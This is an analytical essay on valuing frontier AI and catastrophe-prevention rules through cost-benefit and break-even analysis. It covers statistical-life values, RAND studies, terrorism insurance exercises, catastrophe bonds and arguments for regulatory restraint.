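The pandemic measures have the firmest support, because their benefits may exceed their cost even if they prevent no global catastrophe. One estimate puts the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, compared with the measures' cost of about $30 billion a year. This argument relies on observed dangers, and it covers 94% of the package's cost.

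There is no similar record for AI, so the case for spending on it depends on forecasts. But at the main-case values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley also think the best projects are still available, because they estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on catastrophic AI risk. That figure is based on an estimate for 2020 and is probably out of date.

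The other main complaint was that the risk reduction is guesswork, and officials are usually reluctant to base a large budget on a number nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything known about this one and differ in whatever is uncertain. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand of those worlds. This restatement makes the claim easier to picture but gives no new evidence for it.

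Thornley also argued that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who would treat an uncertain benefit as zero. But nobody can show that the estimate is unbiased. People who choose to work on a danger may overrate both the danger and the remedies. If the true reduction were below 0.06 points, the package as a whole would fail in the main case.

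### Multiplying a VSL by a whole population

At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $2,310 trillion, more than ten times everything the country's households own.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) that a VSL "need not aggregate consistently" across a population. They still use it to value protection from pandemics, because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

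The defense of the sample rule also works for Shulman and Thornley's package. The package costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year for a decade. By this calculation, that protection is worth about $1,960 per person after discounting.

The defense is weaker for larger reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley put each American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade at about 1%. At the same VSL, removing all of that risk would be worth $70,000 per person, or $23 trillion for the country. Paying that much would force people to give up things they badly needed, so they would pay less for each further reduction in risk. A VSL from small risks therefore overstates what a country would pay for a very large reduction, and is most reliable for modest programs.

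Even for small reductions in risk, the right value per life is uncertain. UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* found that this value affected the result more than any other factor. At the $750,000 per expected death that Chevalier inferred from asteroid spending, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only about $136 billion before discounting. They think the VSL they use is probably too low, not too high. American and British government bodies have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered plague is also worse than dying in an accident.

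Boslough (2019) doubts that anyone can put an objective price on irreplaceable losses such as lives, ecosystems and historic cities, because people value them so differently. This is a good reason to distrust a single number, but a government still has to choose how much to spend, and a budget of $4 million a year for asteroids implies some value for the lives at stake.

Another difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the VSL. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014) shows that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when society faces many possible catastrophes. Suppose there are six dangers, and preventing each would cost 20% of national income and be worth slightly more. Each project passes on its own, but together they would cost more than the country earns. The benefits also depend on each other. In the 2020 paper, people would permanently give up more than 10% of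 their consumption to end the threat of major pandemics, but part of that willingness to pay comes from the background risk of economic disasters, so reducing either threat would change the value of reducing the other.

Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion a year, about 0.13% of American output, so these interactions hardly affect it. They matter more for the chapter's general recommendation to fund every catastrophe-preventing measure that passes a cost-benefit test. A government that followed this recommendation would have to assess the measures together, as would one spending on the scale of Jones's 8% of GDP.

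### Foreigners and future people

The package would save far more lives abroad than in the United States. Lowering the risk of a five-billion-death catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points avoids five million expected deaths, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley leave foreign deaths out of their totals, although they think saving foreigners is morally important. They note that the Biden administration counted harm abroad in its social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions.

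Shulman and Thornley leave foreigners out because American taxpayers would pay for the package and their government answers to them. This also makes the argument harder to reject, since someone who cares only about Americans can accept it. But the result then depends on the country's population and wealth. Britain has about a fifth as many people and uses a VSL of around £2 million, so the same package would return less than a tenth as much there and would fail a cost-benefit test badly.

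Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. In their main case, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a coalition. Critics replied that such agreements are hard to reach even when everyone would gain. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. Cost-benefit analysis of that treaty suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain even more if others joined.

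How to count future people is a harder question. If only present lives count, extinction is less than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills five billion people and leaves three billion to rebuild, but it is enormously worse if future lives count too. The choice also affects which projects pass a cost-benefit test. A well-stocked refuge that let a few thousand people survive and restart civilization would save almost nobody alive today, so it does badly in a standard analysis, but it might be among the most valuable things a government could build if future lives count.

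Shulman and Thornley don't deny this, but they object that a government that gave future people full weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers high salaries to stay out of risky fields, maintain sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Voters would remove a government that did this. Many people also reject the idea that it would be a great moral loss if future generations never existed.

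Shulman and Thornley propose a compromise based on what citizens would willingly pay for their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Economists often leave out this kind of altruism because people who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs to them, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't be paying for the refuges. They also expect support to grow. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

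Shulman and Thornley claim that this policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as a fully longtermist one, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending achieves much less. That is plausible for the first few billion dollars of safety research. It is less convincing if critics are right that much of the package would fail the test if officials assessed each measure separately.

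### Later studies

Other economists have since applied similar methods to the whole world. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) estimates the benefit of halving the risk of human extinction between 2026 and 2125 from all causes that are not purely natural. In its model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk and could last at most another 1.6 million years. Halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. The authors multiply this by a population of 8.4 billion and value each year of life at average world output per person, about $13,000.

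The gain stays close to 50 years over a wide range of yearly risks because two effects nearly cancel. When the risk is lower, halving it prevents fewer extinctions, but each one prevented saves a longer future for humanity. The result therefore depends little on which estimate of the risk is right, but only because the model gives people thousands of years from now the same weight as people today.

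That choice separates the article from ordinary government appraisal. It reports that any discount rate above 0.0001% a year, a tiny fraction of the rates agencies use, produces unreasonable results at some levels of risk, including negative benefits from making extinction less likely. The article also gives two different ranges for the same benefit, $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion. Its stated inputs give about $3,900 trillion to $5,400 trillion, so the second range is closer. The article doesn't identify measures that would halve the risk or estimate their cost, so its figures can't support any particular rule.

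Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, applies the VSL directly to AI regulation and reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Herzog multiplies a VSL of $9 million by eight billion people to get a possible loss of $72,000 trillion. Herzog's simulation puts the probability of AI risks Herzog calls "normal" at 0.002% to 0.006% by 2100, which gives an expected loss of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. Herzog recommends banning extremely dangerous uses of AI and regulating the rest lightly or not at all, because the benefits of AI are likely to exceed the expected loss.

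The probability is the weakest part of Herzog's calculation. Herzog derives it from past and projected growth in American productivity, using a theoretical link between economic stability and the use of AI, but productivity data contain no information about how often AI systems will kill people. The calculation also assumes that everyone on Earth would die, even for risks that Herzog distinguishes from extinction. It values lives in poor countries at $9 million each, the same as American lives, although Herzog cites estimates as low as $1 million for them.

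Even if the figures were right, they would not rule out a cheap regulation. The sample rule, which costs $10 billion, would pay for itself by removing 0.7% of an expected global loss of $1.44 trillion, as long as the $10 billion included any benefits forgone. Herzog's case for light regulation therefore depends on those forgone benefits being large, and the paper does not estimate them.

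## What a rule would have to achieve to pay for itself

Shulman and Thornley had to guess how much their package would lower the risk, and critics attacked the guess. Break-even analysis avoids the guess by using the cost of a rule to calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. Readers then decide whether the rule could achieve that reduction.

The formula comes from the one for expected benefit. Baseline probability times effectiveness is the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of the catastrophe. If the expected benefit has to equal the cost, then

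required reduction = cost / loss

The sample rule costs $10 billion. To break even, it would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 1,000 if the catastrophe would kill one million Americans, a loss of $10 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million, the reduction would have to be about 3 in a million.

Dividing the required reduction by the baseline probability gives the effectiveness the rule would need:

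| Deaths | Required reduction | Effectiveness needed if the baseline is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% | Impossible |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 340 million | 1 in 340,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If the sample rule guards only against a million-death catastrophe, anyone who puts the chance of that catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 for the decade should reject the rule. Its costs would exceed its benefits even if it eliminated the risk.

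For smaller disasters, which could happen several times in a decade, it makes more sense to count events. SB 53's damage threshold is $1 billion, so the sample rule would have to prevent ten disasters of that size, or one a year, to cover its cost. If it prevented only five, it would have $5 billion left to justify, and the required reduction in the chance of the million-death catastrophe would fall to 1 in 2,000.

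Break-even analysis removes only one of the disputed numbers, because the analyst still has to choose the loss and therefore the VSL. At the $750,000 per life that Chevalier inferred from asteroid spending, the required reductions are 13 times larger, rising to about 13 in 1,000 for the million-death case and 39 in a million for the death of every American. Discounting at 7% also raises the million-death threshold from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.4 in 1,000 if all the danger comes in the tenth year.

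### Official guidance

Federal agencies already use this method. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, they should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when effects they can't put a price on are likely to be important. They should ask "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefits fall to zero, and explain which unpriced effects matter most. The 2023 revision kept the technique.

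The guidance addresses the common regulatory problem of how to weigh a benefit that has no dollar estimate. Leaving the benefit out of the totals in effect values it at zero, but an agency that merely calls it important could use it to justify any cost. Officials and judges can use a break-even figure to see how large the benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost.

The circular's wording fits benefits such as privacy or dignity, where the agency may know what the rule will do but not what that is worth in dollars. For frontier AI rules, agencies have a standard value for an avoided death but no good estimate of how many deaths a rule would avoid. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the reader has to make a different kind of judgment. Readers can consult their own values to decide what privacy is worth, but the effect of an audit requirement on the chance of an engineered pandemic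 is a question of fact.

A federal agency probably couldn't stop at a break-even figure for a rule as expensive as the sample rule. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the 2003 circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties and suggests using expert judgment to fill gaps in the data. The sample rule costs exactly $1 billion a year, so an agency would have to state some probabilities, even if it thought the break-even figure was the more honest result.

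### How many attacks must a security measure stop?

Terrorism posed much the same problem after September 11, 2001. The United States spent heavily to prevent rare, hard-to-predict attacks, and nobody could observe how many the spending had prevented.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, examined that spending in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the country was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks. They assumed that the extra measures cut the risk by 45%, on top of the protection that already existed, and asked how many attacks there would have to be for the money to be well spent. For attacks that each caused $100 million in damage, about what they expected from a successful version of the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square, the calculation is

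$75 billion / (45% × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was far out of proportion to the danger.

Their result is persuasive because the threshold is far above anything the country has experienced. It is very hard to believe that security measures were deterring hundreds of bombings a year, even though they may deter some plots that nobody hears about and so achieve more than a count of known plots would show.

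But the conclusion depends on the size of the attack. If each attack cost $200 billion, which is within the range of estimates for September 11, the spending would have to prevent 0.8 attacks a year to break even under the same formula. If a nuclear attack cost $5 trillion, it would have to prevent one every 30 years. A reader who worries mainly about nuclear terrorism could therefore accept all of Mueller and Stewart's arithmetic and still support much of the spending. Most arguments for frontier AI rules involve even larger losses, which is why their break-even thresholds are so low.

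Mueller and Stewart also looked at individual measures, which is where the method is most useful for setting a budget. In earlier work on aviation security, they estimated that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while the Federal Air Marshal Service cost about $180 million. At a VSL of $10 million, the doors are easily worth their cost, but the marshals would break even only if they were 18 times as effective as Mueller and Stewart assumed. Analyzing aviation security as a single package would have hidden this difference, and the same could happen with an AI law that combines incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection.

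In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the nonprofit research organization RAND calculated how effective a border rule would have to be to pay for itself. The rule required travelers to show passports or similar documents at American land borders. Using a commercial model built for insurers, they estimated an expected loss from terrorism of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk was half what the model estimated, the rule would have to reduce the loss by 14% to 26%.

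Mueller and Stewart assumed a level of effectiveness and solved for the number of attacks, while Willis and LaTourrette took the risk from a model and solved for the effectiveness. For AI catastrophes, there is no accepted estimate of either the risk or how well a rule would reduce it, so an analyst can solve only for the product of the two. That result is harder to check because a reader has to judge both at once.

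### RAND's studies of AI

RAND has since applied this reasoning to AI. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025) covers disasters from industrial accidents to human extinction. RAND says the report explores what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies to build plausible AI scenarios, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more.

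It makes sense to separate prevention from response because they pay off in different ways. Prevention lowers the chance of a disaster. Mitigation and response reduce the damage from a disaster that happens anyway, so their break-even formula is

required saving if the disaster happens = cost / probability of the disaster

Suppose the government spent the sample rule's $10 billion on emergency response instead. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening, the response would have to save $1 trillion, equivalent to 100,000 lives, to break even. If the chance was 50%, it would have to save only $20 billion. Preparing to respond is therefore easiest to justify for accidents that are fairly likely. Once an extinction event has started, there may be nothing useful to do, so almost all the value would have to come from prevention.

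Jackson expects accidents to be common. His 2026 paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices are. Jackson thinks AI agents will add to the problem because companies are putting them into systems that are already complicated, where they can act faster than people can correct them. Many of the resulting incidents would be far too small to count as national catastrophes, but together they could offset a large share of AI's benefits. The size of that share varies across the paper's four scenarios.

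If Jackson is right, some of the benefit of safety measures will be much easier to verify than a reduction in extinction risk. The sample rule would break even by preventing 10,000 incidents that cost $1 million each, or ten that cost $1 billion each. Insurers and government agencies could compare those numbers with incident records, but they could not observe a fall of 3 in a million in the risk of extinction.

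But a frontier AI rule may not prevent many of these ordinary accidents. Jackson's examples include AI agents that erased companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He argues that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and on the systems around them. Laws such as SB 53 mainly bind developers. A company that gives an agent too much access to its database can lose the data even if the model's developer has published an excellent safety framework. Supporters of a frontier AI rule can count the ordinary accidents it would prevent, but they need to show how it would do so.

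RAND's second study, from March 2026, is a "reality check" on a major national investment of public money in research to make AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to the summary on Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, it uses break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

Including AI's benefits changes the formula. Research that makes AI more reliable could prevent disasters and also make AI more useful, for example if hospitals adopt systems they would otherwise have avoided. Those gains pay for part of the program, and only the remainder has to come from lower risk:

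required reduction = (cost − other benefits) / loss

If a $10 billion research program produced $6 billion in such gains, avoided catastrophes would have to justify only the remaining $4 billion. The required reduction in the risk of a million-death catastrophe would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500. If the gains were worth more than $10 billion, the program would pass a cost-benefit test without preventing any catastrophe. The same might be true of most of the pandemic spending that Shulman and Thornley discuss.

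A rule can have side benefits too, but it can also delay useful products. If the sample rule held back $10 billion of gains from AI not already counted in its cost, every required reduction in the table would double. A research program is less likely to cause such delays, so a favorable result for research spending would not show that a law is worthwhile.

### Who makes the guess?

The obvious objection to break-even analysis is that it leaves someone else to guess how much a rule will reduce risk. If an analyst reports only that the sample rule must lower the risk of extinction by 3 in a million to break even, a legislator has to decide whether it will, usually with less time and knowledge than the analyst had.

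The number may also mislead the legislator. A law won't necessarily reduce the risk by 3 in a million just because that sounds small enough for almost any serious law to achieve. A badly designed reporting requirement, for example, might have no effect on the risk. In a study for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 specialists in AI technology and policy expressed limited optimism about whether most of the legal measures they considered were feasible or desirable.

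A low threshold also means that small increases in risk matter. If lowering the risk of extinction by 3 in a million is worth $10 billion, then raising it by the same amount does $10 billion of harm. A rule might raise the risk if it slowed careful developers and let more reckless ones get ahead, and an increase far too small to detect could make an otherwise worthwhile rule damaging. The break-even formula gives only the size of the effect needed, so the reader also needs some reason to think the rule would lower the risk.

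Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under Barack Obama, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He thinks it works best when an agency can put an upper or lower bound on the missing number, or can find a similar case in which someone has already valued the benefit. Where neither is possible, the agency can still offer what he calls a conditional justification, stating what assumptions would make the rule worthwhile and what information is missing. Officials can then openly debate assumptions that a single estimate of net benefits may hide.

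Mueller and Stewart could settle the question with bounds because no reasonable estimate of the number of attacks came near 1,667 a year. Bounds can also settle it for some AI rules. A rule that costs $10 billion and protects only against a disaster that would kill 100,000 people must cut the risk by one percentage point, so it can't pay for itself if the risk is lower than 1% to begin with. Bounds are much less useful for approving a rule, because that requires a minimum estimate of the rule's effect, which is zero without evidence that the rule does any good.

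The method is still useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Suppose one legislator puts the chance of extinction this decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If both accept the VSL and the $10 billion cost, the sample rule would pay for itself even on the lower estimate if it removed 0.3% of that risk. The legislators could then more usefully discuss what the audits and incident reports would change.

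## Pricing disaster scenarios in lost output and insured losses

A break-even threshold depends on the size of the loss, and the largest losses in this debate come from multiplying a VSL by a whole population. Some researchers would start instead with smaller disasters that people can describe in detail, such as a cloud outage or a nerve-agent attack. Insurers and emergency planners already estimate the damage from similar events, and state laws apply to disasters that cost $1 billion. A legislator who distrusts expert forecasts of extinction can still accept these damage estimates. If preventing these disasters is enough to justify a rule's cost, any reduction in the risk of extinction is an extra benefit.

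### The terrorism exercise

The most detailed proposal comes from Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and two coauthors. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for the federal government to run a yearly exercise for AI catastrophes, modeled on one it already runs for terrorism.

Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurance normally covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers then cut back terrorism coverage. Under the 2002 act, they must offer it to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses from a very large attack.

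Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware takes down a large cloud provider. Each insurer estimates the claims on its policies and divides the total among itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government. A contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. Participation is mandatory for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond.

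In the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers' loss estimates for the Ashburn scenario total about $14.6 billion, nearly 90% of it from the cyberattack. The total for the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, was about $1.5 billion.

For the AI version, the government would write the scenarios and insurers would again estimate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues don't say which office should run it, though the Federal Insurance Office would be an obvious choice. The exercise would produce a loss estimate and a detailed scenario that officials could search for weak points. Researchers already run war games about AI disasters, but these don't produce systematic loss estimates. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, less than 1% of the sample rule's cost.

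However, the terrorism exercise supplies only the loss in the expected-benefit formula. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack happens, so the Ashburn estimate doesn't depend on how likely it is. The current exercise has no step that gives less weight to implausible catastrophes, which is how Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting, the work of assessing and pricing risks, to calm exaggerated fears.

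The program also covers only terrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the program doesn't suit cyber risk, because terrorist attacks probably cause only a fraction of the losses that companies buy cyber insurance against. FDD wants a separate federal program for cyber risk. An AI exercise would also need to cover more than terrorism, since many AI disasters could be accidents.

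### From stories to a loss distribution

An earlier paper adds the missing probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. An analyst who relies on past events will leave out the disasters that haven't happened yet. The paper's method has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one disaster.
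2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters use any real disasters to update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

One example is a past Treasury scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta. In another, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down. Details like these help underwriters estimate the damage and show where someone could have intervened, for example by monitoring requests to the AI model.

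To combine the scenarios, the agency multiplies each disaster's frequency by its average loss and adds the results:

expected loss per year = λ₁ × ξ₁ + λ₂ × ξ₂ + …

Here λ is the expected number of disasters of one kind each year, and ξ is the average loss from each. For the full range of outcomes, the paper uses a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and the size of each loss is also random. The invented numbers below show how it works:

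| Disaster | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cloud outage | 1 in 20 years | $15 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Subway attack that kills 5,000 | 1 in 500 years | $50 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Pandemic that kills 1 million Americans | 1 in 1,000 years | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

The expected loss totals $10.85 billion a year, but about 95% of years would pass with no disaster. If each kind of disaster always costs its average, the standard deviation, which measures how widely yearly losses vary, is about $316 billion. The pandemic accounts for 92% of the expected loss. If the underwriters thought it ten times less likely, the total would fall to $1.85 billion, so careful work on the outage and the subway attack would matter little compared with the guess about the pandemic's likelihood.

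Carpenter and colleagues derive their results mathematically, without simulations, and give no loss estimate for the subway attack. An analyst who doesn't use the method and has only a probability π of noticing a danger underestimates its expected loss by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For the pandemic in the table, an analyst with a 30% chance of considering it would underestimate the expected loss by an average of $7 billion a year. The method helps most in the early rounds, and the agency should continue as long as the next scenario is worth more than it costs to write and price.

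This advantage depends on the underwriters being right on average. The paper also considers the risk that overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to delay or ban AI without good reason. Its main safeguard is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can reply that a frightening story is very unlikely. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the underwriters can tell a 1-in-1,000 danger from a 1-in-10,000 one.

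The simple model also treats disasters as independent, although one could set off another. An AI system trying to cause harm might choose a method missing from the published scenarios, so the agency might have to keep some scenarios secret.

For a frontier AI rule, the agency could have the underwriters price each scenario twice, once under existing law and once with the rule. The difference would be an estimate of the rule's benefit. This would also make the discussion more specific. For example, a duty to report incidents within 72 hours probably wouldn't stop the subway attacker, but a duty to monitor dangerous requests might.

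### Pricing a risk that nobody can insure

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company that had insured it. Insurers are already wary of much smaller AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. EconoFact cites a 2025 news report that OpenAI could not buy enough coverage for the lawsuits it might face.

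Supporters of the exercise can reply that an insurer can estimate the loss in the Treasury's Ashburn question without taking on any new risk. It doesn't need a record of similar attacks, because it knows which buildings and workers it covers and can model the damage to them. Carpenter and colleagues add that many AI disasters would end in kinds of damage that insurers already study. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but companies across the country can now buy coverage.

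Terrorism insurance is a weaker precedent than it looks because the market recovered with the government covering most of the worst losses. Once an insurer's losses exceed its deductible, the government pays 80% of the rest. The program caps total payments at $100 billion a year, but the highest modeled loss from a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack is $625 billion. Insurers have therefore never had to price the full risk of an extreme attack, and the AI catastrophes in the cost-benefit debate are even larger.

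For those catastrophes, the proposals rely on governments and new financial products. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would make the government the insurer of last resort and charge developers fees based on their risk. Surveys of experts, scored to reward honest answers, would determine the fees, so the price would still depend on expert judgment. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the solution may combine government backstops, an insurance fund owned by AI developers, and catastrophe bonds.

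### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond would give part of the risk a market price. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes such bonds for AI, borrowing the idea from insurance against hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and an AI developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event or a set level of losses across the industry. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay higher rates.

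Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would demand an extra four to six times that for taking on a poorly understood risk. The developer's yearly payment would then be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage.

The bond's price would be hard to interpret. Under these assumptions, treating a 12% rate as the expected yearly loss would overstate that loss sixfold. Investors would also demand part of the premium because an AI disaster would probably cause AI stocks to fall just as they lost money on the bond. A $500 million bond would pay out in full long before losses reached the trillions, so its price would be of little use for estimating the chance of a million deaths. No bond could price extinction, because no one would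 be alive to collect the payout.

Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because the trigger is vague. Changes in the price could be more informative than its level. If rates fell when a state passed a frontier AI rule, that would be some evidence that investors expected the rule to work.

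### Jackson's four scenarios

In his July 2026 RAND paper, Jackson looks at the total cost of AI incidents instead of pricing single disasters. He describes four possible futures. The benefits of AI are large in all of them, and only the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption vary. Jackson gives no dollar figures, so the table uses invented ones, with benefits of $100 billion a year in every scenario:

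| Scenario | Incidents | Costs | Net benefit | Net benefit if costs are 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and mostly local | $10 billion | $90 billion | $90.5 billion |
| 2 | Larger or more frequent, and some may spread | $95 billion | $5 billion | $9.75 billion |
| 3 | Major disruption across industries or countries | $103 billion | −$3 billion | $2.15 billion |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic and widespread | $200 billion | −$100 billion | −$90 billion |

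The scenarios describe the world as a whole, but a single country could do better or worse depending on how well it limits the damage. In the third and fourth scenarios, even countries that use little AI suffer from incidents elsewhere. The last column is based on Jackson's example of a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs. In the second scenario, the lower costs nearly double its yearly net benefit. With the table's numbers, a country that started five years late would overtake the leader about five years after starting. In the third scenario, the same cost advantage turns a small loss into a small gain.

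Jackson uses this example to argue that managing AI risk can make a country more competitive as well as safer. The argument is strongest in the middle scenarios, where benefits and costs are nearly equal. But the 5% cut in costs is an assumption, and the example treats it as free. If safety measures also lowered benefits by 5%, the net benefit in the second scenario would fall from $5 billion to $4.75 billion.

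### Counting lost output instead of lives

Another way to price a disaster is by the output that the economy loses. Suppose the catastrophe that kills one million Americans also reduces a $30 trillion economy by 5% for two years. The lost output is $3 trillion. As before, the sample rule lowers the probability from 1% to 0.9%, and the result depends on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Loss | Expected benefit | Cost |
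|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at a VSL of $10 million | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Lost output | $3 trillion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Insured losses, if they equal the highest modeled terrorist attack | $625 billion | $0.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Deaths and survivors' lost output | $12.8 trillion | $12.8 billion | $10 billion |

The rule breaks even when the analyst counts deaths. If the analyst counts only lost output, the rule would have to remove a third of the risk, instead of a tenth, to break even. The last row leaves out the output the victims would have produced, because the VSL already reflects their lost income. The victims are only about 0.3% of the population, so most of the 5% fall in output comes from disruption to everyone else.

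Insured losses depend on what a disaster damages. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the nearly 3,000 deaths on September 11 represent a loss of about $30 billion, half of what insurers lost in the attacks. A pandemic doesn't damage buildings, so its insured losses could be tiny compared with the value of the lives lost.

Measured output also leaves out most of what makes a catastrophe terrible. A disease that killed only retired people might barely reduce it. It doesn't include pain or grief, and hospital care and rebuilding increase it.

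Even so, legislators may find lost output easier to accept than a price for a life. They already use forecasts of growth and tax revenue, and they have seen recessions. Federal revenue is around 17% of GDP, so losing $3 trillion of output would cost the government roughly $500 billion in taxes. An output figure can also serve as a minimum estimate of the harm. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs on output alone, objections to the value of a statistical life (VSL) don't affect the result. A rule that fails this test may still be worthwhile once the analyst adds the deaths.

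The choice matters much less for extinction. If every American died, the country would lose $30 trillion of output every year from then on. At a 7% discount rate, the present value of that loss is about $430 trillion, an eighth of the figure based on the VSL. Lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would still be worth $430 billion, or 43 times the cost of the sample rule.

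## The case that the same accounting argues for restraint

Lost output and lost lives can count against a frontier AI rule as well as for it. If AI will raise incomes and cure diseases, a rule that delays it by a year means a year without the extra income, and deaths that the cures would have prevented. These losses are part of the rule's cost, and some writers think they are large enough to make its costs exceed its benefits.

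### Certain benefits against disputed risks

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues for restraint in a handbook chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden disagree with him in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but quote his main comparison, which sets "the certainty of substantial benefits" against a danger that experts dispute.

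McGinnis adds that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would hold back harmless work too. He argues that a national law might help rogue states get ahead and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would postpone regulation until officials know more and subsidize safe kinds of AI in the meantime.

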